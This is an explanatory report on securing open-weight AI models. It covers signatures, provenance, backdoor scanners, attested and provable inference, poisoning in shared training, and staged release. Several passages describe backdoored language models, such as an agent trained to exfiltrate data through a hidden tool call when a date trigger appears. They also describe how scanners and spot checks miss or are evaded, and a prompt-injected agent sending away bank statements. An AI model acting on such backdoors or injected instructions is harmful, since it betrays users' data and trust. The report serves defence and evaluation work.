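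A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one byte produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash using a modern method such as SHA-256.

Hashes make it easy to find exact copies of a known bad file. The German site KIberblick found one of the five malicious models on Ollama, another service that distributes models (*Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, 2026). The hash in Ollama's listing matched the one in Düzgün's report, so KIberblick did not have to download the model. But an attacker can give the file a new hash by changing one byte.

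A hash on a download page does not protect users from someone who controls the page, because that person can replace both the file and the hash. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face made this a practical concern, although the company told Axios that it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models (*Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*, 2026). A digital signature made before upload would let users check for themselves whether a model had been tampered with.

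The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has developed a common way to sign models:

1. The publisher's software calculates a hash for every file in the model's folder and puts the hashes in a list.
2. The publisher signs the list with a private key, a secret number that only the publisher should have.
3. The user's software calculates the hashes again, compares them with the list, and uses a matching public key to check the signature. If anyone has changed, removed or added a file, the check fails.

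Keeping a private key safe for years is difficult, and a thief who steals it can sign anything. Sigstore, a free signing service, removes the need for a long-lived key. A publisher logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links a temporary key to that account for a few minutes. It also records each signature in a public log, which the publisher can watch for signatures that someone else has made in its name. A thief who takes over the account can still sign files, but the log makes this easier to notice.

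Signatures are most useful against counterfeits. In May 2026, an account on Hugging Face copied the description of Privacy Filter, an OpenAI model, and added a program that stole data from Windows computers. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports that the repository became one of the site's top trending ones. The Hacker News (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours, and says the attackers probably inflated both to make the repository look trustworthy. The attackers could not have produced OpenAI's signature, but this would protect users only if OpenAI signed its models and users' software rejected unsigned ones.

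The home user's file is harder to verify. The developer may have signed the original model, but the volunteer who compressed it changed nearly every byte, so the hashes no longer match and the developer's signature does not cover the user's copy. The volunteer can sign the compressed file, which would let the user check that it came from that account and that nobody has changed it since. This is useful if the volunteer has published reliable files for years, but it does not show that the file is safe, because Mir2k could also have put valid signatures on its files.

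### Tracing a model's ancestry

A component list, or bill of materials, records what went into a model, such as its parent model, training data and software. If someone later finds a backdoor in the parent, a hub can use the lists to warn people who have downloaded models derived from it. But the publisher writes the list and can leave things out or lie, so it helps to be able to check the claimed parent.

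Comparing weights can show whether one model was derived from another. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately have very different weights even if they share a design. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a derivative's weights stay much closer to its parent's than to those of any unrelated model. A merged model's weights lie between those of its parents. An owner can disguise a derivative by reordering the units inside the network, which changes the file but not the model's behaviour, so the better methods compare properties that do not depend on the order. These methods cannot trace a model trained from scratch on another model's answers, because the two need not have similar weights.

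The home user's copy allows a much stricter test. In the simplest kind of compression, the software rounds each weight to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced values. If the gap between these values is s, every weight in the copy should satisfy

|w_copy − w_original| ≤ s / 2

Here w_copy is the weight in the compressed file and w_original is the same weight in the developer's file. A larger difference means somebody did more than round the numbers. More elaborate compression methods need a looser limit. If the volunteer publishes the exact software and settings, and the software gives the same result each time, someone else can repeat the compression and compare the hashes. A hub could do this automatically for popular models, or make the compressed copies itself and sign them. Most home users' computers could not handle the original.

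A weight watermark is a mark that a developer adds to a model to recognise it later. It may be a faint pattern in the weights or an unusual answer to a secret question. Watermarks mainly help the developer, for example by showing that another company has used the model without permission, but they can also help researchers find derivatives of a model with a known fault. Anyone with the weights can try to remove the mark. Casper and colleagues list tracing the origins of models among the open technical problems for open-weight AI, partly because nobody clearly understands how widely derivatives spread or how people use them.

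### Why file scanners miss backdoors in the weights

Knowing the true parent of a model does not help if the parent has a backdoor. A backdoored model's file contains only ordinary weights, so a file scanner has no code to find, and saving the model in the safetensors format preserves the harmful behaviour. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the backdoor's trigger. Research by Anthropic found that several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors.

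A backdoor is especially dangerous in an agent. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an open-weight agent that its authors trained to send data out with an extra tool call whenever the date in its instructions was in 2026. The reply the user saw stayed the same. Filtering incoming text would not help, because agents normally read dates, but limiting where the agent can send data would still work.

Microsoft (2026) built a scanner based on three patterns in backdoored models. First, the models tend to memorize the examples used to train the backdoor. Second, when the trigger appears, their attention concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest of the message, and their answers become much less varied. Third, they often respond to only part of the trigger. The scanner prompts a model to repeat fragments of its training data, picks out suspicious phrases, and tests which of them produce these effects.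 It requires no advance knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, made about 800 backdoored models for testing such methods. They assumed that the tester knows which behaviour to look for, such as answering requests the model should refuse. Their most successful method added candidate words to test prompts and ranked the words by how often they produced that behaviour. Three methods that used the model's internal calculations to search for a trigger never found one, only phrases that made the model misbehave for other reasons.

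TRACE, a method described in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), compares the change that fine-tuning made to a model's weights with known harmful and harmless changes.

| Method | What the tester needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights | Found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed response; no false alarms on 13 clean models |
| Ranking candidate words | The weights and the behaviour to look for | Ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 tests |
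| TRACE | The change in the weights and examples of backdoored changes | AUROC of 0.72 |

AUROC is the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen backdoored example a higher score than a clean one. Guessing would give 0.5, so 0.72 is better than chance but much too low to certify models.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the figures for Microsoft's result, which is the strongest of the three. But 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Even a 1% rate would produce more than 30,000 false alarms across Hugging Face. The largest model in the test had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than gpt-oss-120b. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and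 that it can miss other backdoors, including the secret questions and answers that some developers use as watermarks.

The ranking method would do worse in practice than in the table, because Hughes and colleagues included the planted trigger among the roughly 24,000 candidates. A tester could try every word or piece of a word that a model recognises, but could not try every possible phrase. Some backdoors have no special phrase. In one set of models, the trigger was any discussion of a particular famous person, whom the model then described negatively.

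A partial finding could still help a reviewer decide what to test next. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found phrases close to the trigger of a backdoored Llama model, although none of them activated the backdoor. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, likewise recommends his own detection tools for choosing which models to examine more closely, but not for declaring a model clean. For now, a hub can responsibly report signs of a backdoor, but it cannot promise that a model has no backdoor.

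### Who controls the checks

As with skills, blocking every flagged file would shut out honest publishers, possibly many of them given PickleScan's error rate. Blocking makes more sense once a person has confirmed that a file is malicious, as with the five Malspark models. For pickle files, the hub could offer a safetensors copy first and put the original behind a warning, so that people with older software can still download it.

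The more people rely on one hub, the more its owner's decisions matter. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, mentions Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. The purchase gives a large chip company influence over which models people see and which warnings they get. Hugging Face also has rules on models with their safeguards removed, but unlike a malware scan, those rules restrict users.

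Open files let outsiders check the hub's work. Düzgün needed no special access to scan every public repository, and found malware that the hub was still distributing. Hubs could make these checks easier by publishing the reason for each warning, keeping a public record of removals and giving publishers a way to appeal.

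## The case for verifying computers that users do not control

A model hub can check the file that the home user downloads, but it can't check what happens when she sends a large job to someone else's computer. The operator receives her accounts and sends back text. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) warns that the text alone does not reliably show which model wrote it.

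Many operators promise "zero data retention", meaning that they keep no copy of a request after answering it. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) objects that customers get no evidence that the software works this way. In November 2026, the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, then disconnected three of them, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026). Kang reports that OpenRouter also stopped treating 125 services as zero-retention.

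The people who build private cloud services and decentralised AI projects think that a user who must rely on someone else's computer should be able to check it. No single method covers all three promises she may want to check: that the operator ran the stated model, that her data stayed private, and that nobody poisoned a model that many people trained together.

| Method | Stated model ran | Data stayed private | Shared model not poisoned |
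|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation: hardware signs a statement of what software is running | Yes | Yes, if that software leaks nothing | No |
| Fingerprints: someone re-runs a job and compares the results | Very probably | No | Only if participants do nothing except run a fixed model |
| Cryptographic proofs of a computation | Yes | No | No |
| Robust averaging: the coordinator limits the effect of extreme contributions | No | No | Partly |
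| Secure aggregation: the coordinator sees only the total | No | Yes, for the people who contribute | No, and it makes poisoning harder to find |

### How attestation works

A model has to read a request to answer it, so the user can't simply keep the request encrypted. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but according to Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), they did not yet scale to large language models. Private cloud services instead decrypt the request inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the computer that the hardware isolates from other software and from the operator's staff.

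Apple's Private Cloud Compute, launched in 2024, handles requests that are too heavy for an iPhone or a Mac. In simplified form, Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the following steps:

1. Apple adds a hash of every version of the server software to a public log. Nobody can remove an entry without detection. Apple publishes the software itself within 90 days.
2. Each server's hardware calculates hashes of the software it has loaded and signs them. This attestation also vouches for a public key that others can use to encrypt messages to the server.
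3. The user's device compares the signed hashes with the log.
4. If they match, the device encrypts the request with the server's key, so that other computers along the way cannot read it.
5. The server answers the request and deletes it.

The attestation is useful only because the software it describes has no easy way to leak data. Apple left out remote login and general-purpose logging, so its engineers cannot read requests while repairing a server. An outside company also relays each request and hides the user's internet address, so someone who had broken into one server would struggle to steer a particular person's requests to it.

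Phala, NEAR AI and Venice offer similar services for people who don't use Apple devices. Miller explains that an outsider can audit such a service by reading the public source code, checking that the published hashes match the software built from it, and comparing those hashes with the attestation. Public logs of old attestations let auditors check what ran on an earlier day. Apple publishes its finished programs but only part of their source code, which makes them harder to study.

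OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was also testing private inference (inference means running a finished model to get an answer). But protected hardware does not guarantee good security. Phala, which runs only on such hardware, was apparently one of the three providers that OpenRouter disconnected. A service can still leak requests if the attested program has a flaw, or if a reseller decrypts them before they reach the protected machine.

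### Chip makers and physical attacks

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the key that signs it. That key comes from the chip's maker, usually Intel, AMD or NVIDIA, so the user has to trust the maker to have designed the chip well and protected its keys.

In 2025, researchers at Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology published *TEE.fail*, an attack on the newest protected hardware from Intel and AMD. They extracted secret keys using a device that reads the traffic between a processor and its memory. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that the parts cost less than $1,000. An attacker with a stolen attestation key can make an unprotected computer pass as a protected one, including for AI work on NVIDIA chips. Two attacks published shortly before, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on computers with an older type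 of memory.

The attacker needs physical access to the machine and, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), control of its operating system. Intel and AMD responded that they do not design their products to stop physical attacks. That position is reasonable for a computer in a guarded data centre that the attacker has to break into, but it is much less reassuring in a decentralised network, where the operator the user distrusts may keep the machine in a spare room and control everything on it.

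Apple tries to make physical tampering difficult. It photographs the components of its servers in high resolution before sealing them, fits a tamper switch, and checks the servers again when they arrive, while an outside observer monitors the process. In June 2026 it extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, which use NVIDIA and Intel chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that attestation there depends on at least two independent suppliers for components that could leak user data, so an attacker who stole one supplier's key would still need another's. A group of volunteers could hardly afford all this. Apple puts such defences in its highest level of confidential inference, according to Converge Digest.

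### Fingerprints of a computation

Decentralised projects often use a cheaper check that works on ordinary graphics cards. Someone re-runs part of the work and compares the results. Requiring an exact match doesn't work because different chips round numbers differently, so two computers may both run the same model correctly and get slightly different results.

TOPLOC, a method from the company Prime Intellect, allows for these differences (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025). The operator records the largest values in the model's internal activity and compresses them into a fingerprint of 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, storing the full activity from which those values are taken would require about 262,000 bytes. A checker with the same weights processes the prompt and the reply, then compares the largest values with the fingerprint. The check accepts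 small rounding differences and rejects the larger ones that a different model or a changed prompt produces. In the team's tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms.

Checking a reply is faster than generating it, because a model has to write a reply one token at a time but can process a finished one all at once. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) puts the speedup at up to 100 times.

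The training of INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, used TOPLOC. Volunteers' computers ran the current version of the model on mathematics and programming problems, and a trusted group of computers used the answers to improve it. The volunteers' computers did about four and a half times as much computation as the trusted ones. Making TOPLOC's fingerprints slowed the volunteers' computers by only about 1%.

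A fingerprint alone would have left the volunteers some ways to cheat:

- A volunteer could have a small model write an answer, then run the large model over it once to produce a valid fingerprint. The checkers therefore also looked at how likely the large model was to have chosen each token.
- A volunteer could save work by cutting answers short. The checkers required each answer either to reach the maximum length or to end where the model gave stopping a probability above 10%.
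- A volunteer could choose easy problems. The software assigned problems by a formula that the checkers could repeat.

These checks do not protect privacy. The operator reads every prompt, and so does whoever re-runs the job. That was harmless for INTELLECT-2, which used public problems, but the home user would have to show her accounts to a second stranger. She could instead test the operator with made-up accounts, if the operator could not tell them from real ones.

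### The arithmetic of spot checks

Nobody has to re-run every job. Suppose checkers re-run a random 5% of jobs and always recognise a false result. A worker who cheats on one job has a 95% chance of escaping. If the worker cheats on 60 jobs, the chance of escaping every time is 0.95^60, or about 5%, so the chance of getting caught is about 95%. In general it is

1 − (1 − q)^k

where q is the share of jobs that the checkers re-run and k is the number of jobs on which the worker cheats.

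| Jobs on which the worker cheats | Chance that checkers catch the worker |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 60 | 95% |
| 90 | 99% |

The size of the penalty also matters. If cheating saves a worker s per job, the penalty is D, and q is the chance that a job is checked, cheating loses money on average when q · D is greater than s. If 5% of jobs are checked, the penalty must be more than 20 times the saving. INTELLECT-2 fined and expelled workers who submitted bad results. Expulsion alone would deter few people if they could rejoin for free under another name.

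The calculation assumes that workers cannot predict which jobs the checkers will choose. Checking a sample of jobs also works better against repeated cheating than against a single attack. An operator who uses a cheaper model to save money has to do so many times to gain much, and will probably get caught. A criminal who wants to change one account number in one reply has a 95% chance of escaping detection, and even if the reply is checked, the user may already have sent the money.

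### Proofs that need no re-running

With a cryptographic proof, the user can check every answer without the model's weights or a powerful computer. The operator first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights, and then sends each answer with a proof that those weights produced it from the user's prompt. Making a false proof that passes the check is practically impossible if the underlying cryptography is sound. A zero-knowledge proof also reveals nothing about the weights, so a company with a closed model can use one. The operator can still read the user's prompt.

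These proofs used to work only for small models. In 2024, a system called zkLLM could handle models of up to 13 billion parameters, with each proof taking up to 15 minutes. Two open-source systems from November 2026 go much further. One is FlashProve, from Anthropic and academic and industry partners. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports its costs. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents the other system.

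| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion work on each token | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters |
| Speed on one graphics chip | About 110 tokens a second | About 44 tokens a second |
| Computation compared with running the model alone | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
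| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two slowdowns have different baselines, so they do not show that Sable is more efficient. The systems also prove different things. Solberg explains that, by default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the model's top choice for what comes next. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard. Sable checks the whole reply, including where it stops and the random numbers used to choose words. Those numbers depend on a value from the user, so an operator can't keep re-running a request until it gets a reply it prefers.

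Proofs require exact arithmetic, so both systems replace the model with a version that calculates in whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 agreed with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. For two other models, Sable's versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals in general knowledge and mathematics. The operator has to serve the whole-number version, and the user's proof applies to that close approximation rather than to the published model.

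At public prices for computing, a Sable proof of a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. A user may accept that price for a medical question but not for every step of an agent that makes many requests. If she used proofs only as spot checks, demanding them for a random 5% of her requests after receiving the answers, the average cost would fall to about 0.3 cents per request. For an open-weight model, re-running the request is cheaper still if she can find somebody she trusts to do it, because it takes about as much computation as the original answer, while a proof takes 40 or more times as much.

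Some researchers apply spot checks inside a single computation. The method in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only randomly chosen layers of a model and has handled one with 70 billion parameters, although only in a single run. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. With the paper's own method, the operator commits to all the values in the calculation in about 6 milliseconds, and the user checks a few of them in 12 milliseconds. Sampling is faster but less certain, since an operator who changed a small part of the calculation might go undetected.

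Full proofs are still slow across the field. A comparison in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) found that they take about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token, with slowdowns of 10 to 1,000 times. Software errors are also a risk. Anthropic's team proved in the proof assistant Lean that FlashProve's protocol is sound, but Pogorelec notes that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match.

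No system in the table hides the prompt from the operator. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a cryptographic protocol meant to provide both privacy and verification. The protocol lets a user run the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 while storing 179 MB on her own machine, instead of the 140 GB that the whole model would take up.

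### Averaging contributions from strangers

Shared training creates a risk of poisoning. In a common arrangement, a coordinator sends the current model to many participants. Each trains it on their own data and returns an update, which is a set of suggested changes to the weights. The coordinator averages the updates, applies the result and begins another round. Hospitals could train a model together this way without sharing their patients' records.

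One participant can badly distort a plain average. Suppose five participants suggest changing one weight by 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 100. The mean is 104 / 5 = 20.8, although the four honest participants all suggested values between 0.9 and 1.1. The median, or middle value, is 1.0. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, gives about 1.03. Methods like these are called robust averaging, and the simplest apply the same rule to each weight separately.

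Robust averaging needs an honest majority. If three of the five participants suggested 100, the median would be 100. On an open network, one person may be able to join under three names, so the coordinator has to make extra identities costly, for example by asking for a deposit. A patient attacker can also suggest 1.1 every time, which looks honest, and small pushes in the same direction can add up over thousands of rounds.

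The rule can also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. If nine participants train on English text and one trains on Welsh, the updates from the Welsh text will often look extreme, and a median may discard what that person joined to contribute.

Cryptographic proofs can cover training as well as inference. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates that proving the operations it covers on a 512-token sample takes 16 to 131 seconds for models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. But these proofs do not solve the problem, because someone who trains correctly on poisoned data can still produce a valid one.

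INTELLECT-2 avoided the problem by never averaging strangers' updates. The volunteers received the weights and the problems from the project and had to return text that the model had actually produced, which left them little room to insert anything of their own. The trusted computers calculated every change to the weights, so the project was less decentralised than its network of volunteers suggests. Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledge that the software coordinating the volunteers was also centralised.

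### Why hiding contributions makes poisoning harder to find

Even when data stays at each hospital, the model updates a hospital sends can reveal information about its records. Secure aggregation prevents the coordinator from seeing individual updates. Each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose A and B choose 37, A and C choose 12, and B and C choose 5. A then adds 49, B subtracts 32 and C subtracts 17, so the coordinator gets the correct total when it sums the three updates.

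| Participant | True value | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | + 37 + 12 | 50.0 |
| B | 1.1 | − 37 + 5 | −30.9 |
| C | 0.9 | − 12 − 5 | −16.1 |
| Total | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |

The coordinator learns that the total is 3.0 and the mean is 1.0, but none of the true values. Real systems choose masks that make each value sent look random, and they can still recover the total if someone disconnects partway through.

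The coordinator can no longer calculate a median, because that requires the separate values. In the earlier example with five participants, it would see only the total of 104. That total might look suspicious, but the coordinator could not tell who had sent 100 or leave that value out. A subtler attack would not produce a suspicious total.

Each remedy has a drawback. Participants can attach a zero-knowledge proof that their value lies within a permitted range, say from −2 to 2. An attacker could then send at most 2, so the mean of the five values would be 1.2 instead of 20.8, but the proof would not prevent manipulation within that range. The coordinator could also divide participants into small groups, add up each group's updates securely, and take the median of the group averages. This reveals more about each person, because each update is mixed with fewer others. A third option is to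 calculate the median inside attested hardware, which brings back the dependence on chip makers.

### A verified program can still be unsafe

Verification shows that a particular program ran, not that the program is safe. If the home user's chosen model has a backdoor, an attested server will still run it, and a cryptographic proof will confirm that the harmful answer came from that model's weights. Similarly, in a prompt injection attack, a proof can show that the model did write an instruction to send away her bank statements after reading a hostile email.

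Verification does let people apply what they learn about one copy of a model to copies on other machines. Pogorelec points out that outside evaluators otherwise cannot confirm that a company serves the model they tested. This works particularly well with open weights. Anyone can calculate Sable's commitment from the published file, Solberg notes, so a user could make sure that a remote computer runs the same weights that a researcher has examined for backdoors. (A signature on the file would tell her who published it, but not what the remote computer runs.)

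### Who holds the keys

A home user can check a remote server without anyone losing any of the four freedoms. The operator can still change the software but cannot pass off the changed version as the one the user asked for. If the user's own program holds the list of versions she accepts, she can add a modified version that she trusts.

Private Cloud Compute gives an iPhone owner strong protection from the operator of the data centre, but she still has to accept Apple's decisions about what runs there. Apple's devices accept only server software that Apple has approved, wherever the server is. Researchers can inspect that software and report problems, but the owner cannot set her phone to use an improved version on somebody else's server.

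The same hardware in a user's own computer could lock her out, as Schoen warned in 2003. For example, an online service could refuse her if she has removed the advertising from her agent or tightened its permissions. A developer could encrypt a model's weights so that they run only on approved machines, which is a form of limited release. Governments may also use verification. Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help check whether AI companies comply with rules on the pace of development. The proofs would then restrain the companies that build the models, and regulators would decide what they had to prove.

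## The case for delaying or restricting the release of some models

Checks on files and remote computers do not stop someone from running a private copy of a model to attack other people, and further training may undo the safeguards in its weights. Some researchers and developers conclude that, for the most capable models, the last reliable chance to prevent misuse is before the weights are public, so they would restrict or delay the release of those models.

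Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, want developers to open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can manage its risks. They point to mid-2025, when Anthropic had warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and DeepSeek had published an updated R1 that beat Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure knowledge of weapons, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous. Still, one company's caution achieves little if another publishes a similar model, so Özcan and colleagues ask government AI safety institutes to develop shared tests and thresholds.

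Tse and colleagues come from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, and Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models. They put more weight on the benefits of openness and usually ask which release channel suits a model rather than whether to release it at all.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose stricter rules. Independent bodies such as national AI safety institutes would sort models into three tiers, and the public could not download the weights of any model in the top tier. A model could be placed in that tier for its autonomy alone. This criterion is awkward for open models, because anyone can connect a modest model to tools and let it act alone, and its developer cannot know in advance whether someone will.

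### Steps between a closed service and public weights

A developer has several ways to let outsiders examine or adapt a model before publishing it, or instead of publishing it.

| Step | What outsiders can audit | What they can modify | Can the developer still withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed service | Answers to their own requests | Only their instructions to the model | Yes |
| Outside testing | Answers, sometimes with safeguards off | Usually nothing | Yes |
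| Hosted fine-tuning | Behaviour before and after training | A copy on the provider's servers | Yes |
| Vetted access to the weights | Weights and internal activity | Experimental copies in a controlled setting | Yes |
| Gated download | Everything in the weights | Anything, within the terms they accepted | Only if every recipient cooperates |
| Split model | The published part | The published part | Only the part held back |
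| Hardware-locked model | Whatever the key allows | Whatever the key allows | Yes, while the lock holds |
| Public weights | Everything in the weights | Anything | No |

The American company Thinking Machines sells hosted fine-tuning, in which the provider keeps the weights, through its Tinker service. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company argues that hosted fine-tuning offers most of the benefits of openness because customers can change how the model behaves, while the provider can still monitor use and cut off access. However, customers must send their data to the provider.

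Özcan and colleagues base their scheme for gated downloads on dbGaP and the UK Biobank, which release genetic and health data only to approved researchers who accept security rules. A person who downloads weights this way can run and change them locally, but may not pass them on. The arrangement is fragile because a single leak makes the weights public. In 2023, Meta gave researchers the first Llama model on request, and within about a week somebody had posted it online.

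The developer of a split model publishes part of it and keeps the rest, as with the removable modules in GRAM. A hardware-locked model has encrypted weights that a chip decrypts only with an authorised key. Özcan and colleagues mention a related method, Deep-Lock, that aims to let only people with the key modify a model. Tse and colleagues note that nobody has demonstrated such locks on a frontier model. A lock relies on the chip to keep the decrypted weights secret, so a physical attack like those on attested hardware might extract a copy that runs anywhere.

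### Three zones and four factors

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones according to the risk that remains after the developer has added safeguards:

- **Green:** the developer publishes the weights. The risk has to be acceptable even for copies whose safeguards somebody has removed.
- **Yellow:** the developer restricts the release or carries it out in stages, for example by starting with vetted researchers or an API.
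- **Red:** the developer suspends the release and evaluates the model again later.

A closed model in the yellow zone can stay on the market with identity checks, filters and monitoring. An open model loses these controls once it is released, so any restrictions have to be applied before release. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, other people have to strengthen their defences.

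Four factors determine where the threshold lies. The deployment environment covers where people run the model and who oversees them. The threat source is whoever or whatever might cause harm, including attackers, careless users and faults in the model. Enabling capability is how much the model could contribute to a particular harm without extra safeguards. Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover, which depends on measures such as prompt software repairs and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. A model crosses the threshold when the first three factors together create more risk than the society can absorb.

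Suppose a company allows its closed models to score up to 60 on a test of hacking ability. An open model that scores 50 may still be more dangerous, because further training might raise its score to 65 and nobody would be watching how people used it. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open model by the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of it. A public release also reaches novices, skilled developers, professional teams and rich organisations at once. A professional team can remove the safeguards and share the result, so a novice needs no skill to get around them. For these reasons an open model should meet a stricter limit than a closed one.

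The numbers in this example are invented, because the framework gives none. Tse and colleagues ask for an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor, and they accept that different developers will reach different conclusions about the same model. This makes the framework easy to adapt to new evidence, but an outsider would struggle to show that a developer had put a model in the wrong zone.

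### What a release adds to existing danger

The most common argument for publishing a capable model is that attackers already have something as good. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

How much danger a new open model seems to add depends on what the developer compares it with. Suppose the best existing open model can complete 30 of 100 hacking tasks, the best closed model 60, and the new model 35. The new model can complete five more tasks than the best open model, but it seems to add no danger when compared with the closed one. The comparison with the closed model understates the danger because that model's provider can detect attacks and ban the attacker.

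Small additions also accumulate. Six releases that each add five tasks would take open models from 30 tasks to 60, although none would look alarming alone. Tse and colleagues recommend reviewing the cumulative trend as well as each release. They would also require an outside audit and the most intensive testing for a model that exceeds the best closed models, but only simplified checks for one far below them.

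Several groups have estimated how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, tracks general ability, and Lee and Barry (2026), also at Epoch AI, compared hacking ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), as did the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in its assessment of GLM-5.2 (2026).

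| Estimate | Ability | Open models tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The best since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

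AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its tests open models were catching up. The October estimate is based on a different measure and does not show that the gap has widened again. It puts GLM-5.3 at about the level of the best closed models in early 2026, before the large jump in hacking ability that AISI saw in two closed models that April.

AISI regards the gap as time to prepare. Defenders who can use the best closed models have a few months to find and repair flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. If defenders use the time badly, those abilities will do more damage when they become public.

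The number of months by which an open model trails closed ones does not measure how much damage it could do. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, shortly before its weights were due to become public. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model never ran its own code on a target, the most serious outcome, in 41 tasks based on real software flaws. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 of the tasks on average. Kimi K3 did complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of attack.

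### GLM-5.3, and a different approach

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A Concordia AI researcher said this was, to their knowledge, the first time a Chinese company had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay, according to ChinaTechNews's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Concordia later wrote its framework with Z.ai, using GLM-5.3 as an example, so the framework is not an independent judgement of the release.

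The company had trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, but the model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), states that its hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Within two hours, GLM-5.3 solved 105 of 869 test tasks that require exploiting a flaw, while GLM-5.2 solved 29. Both models share the same base, and all the improvement came from further training. Anyone who had tested GLM-5.2 only as released would have greatly underestimated what a company with enough resources could train it to do.

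Z.ai released the model in stages. It first had selected security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access through an API, and published the weights on Hugging Face on 28 August. The company had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, a downloaded copy includes only the refusal training. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after release, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

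The delay could still help if defenders used the time. Z.ai reported that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it offered to scan open-source projects. But its model card includes hacking scores and no results from the two weeks of safety evaluation. Outsiders cannot tell what the testing changed or what result would have persuaded the company to wait longer.

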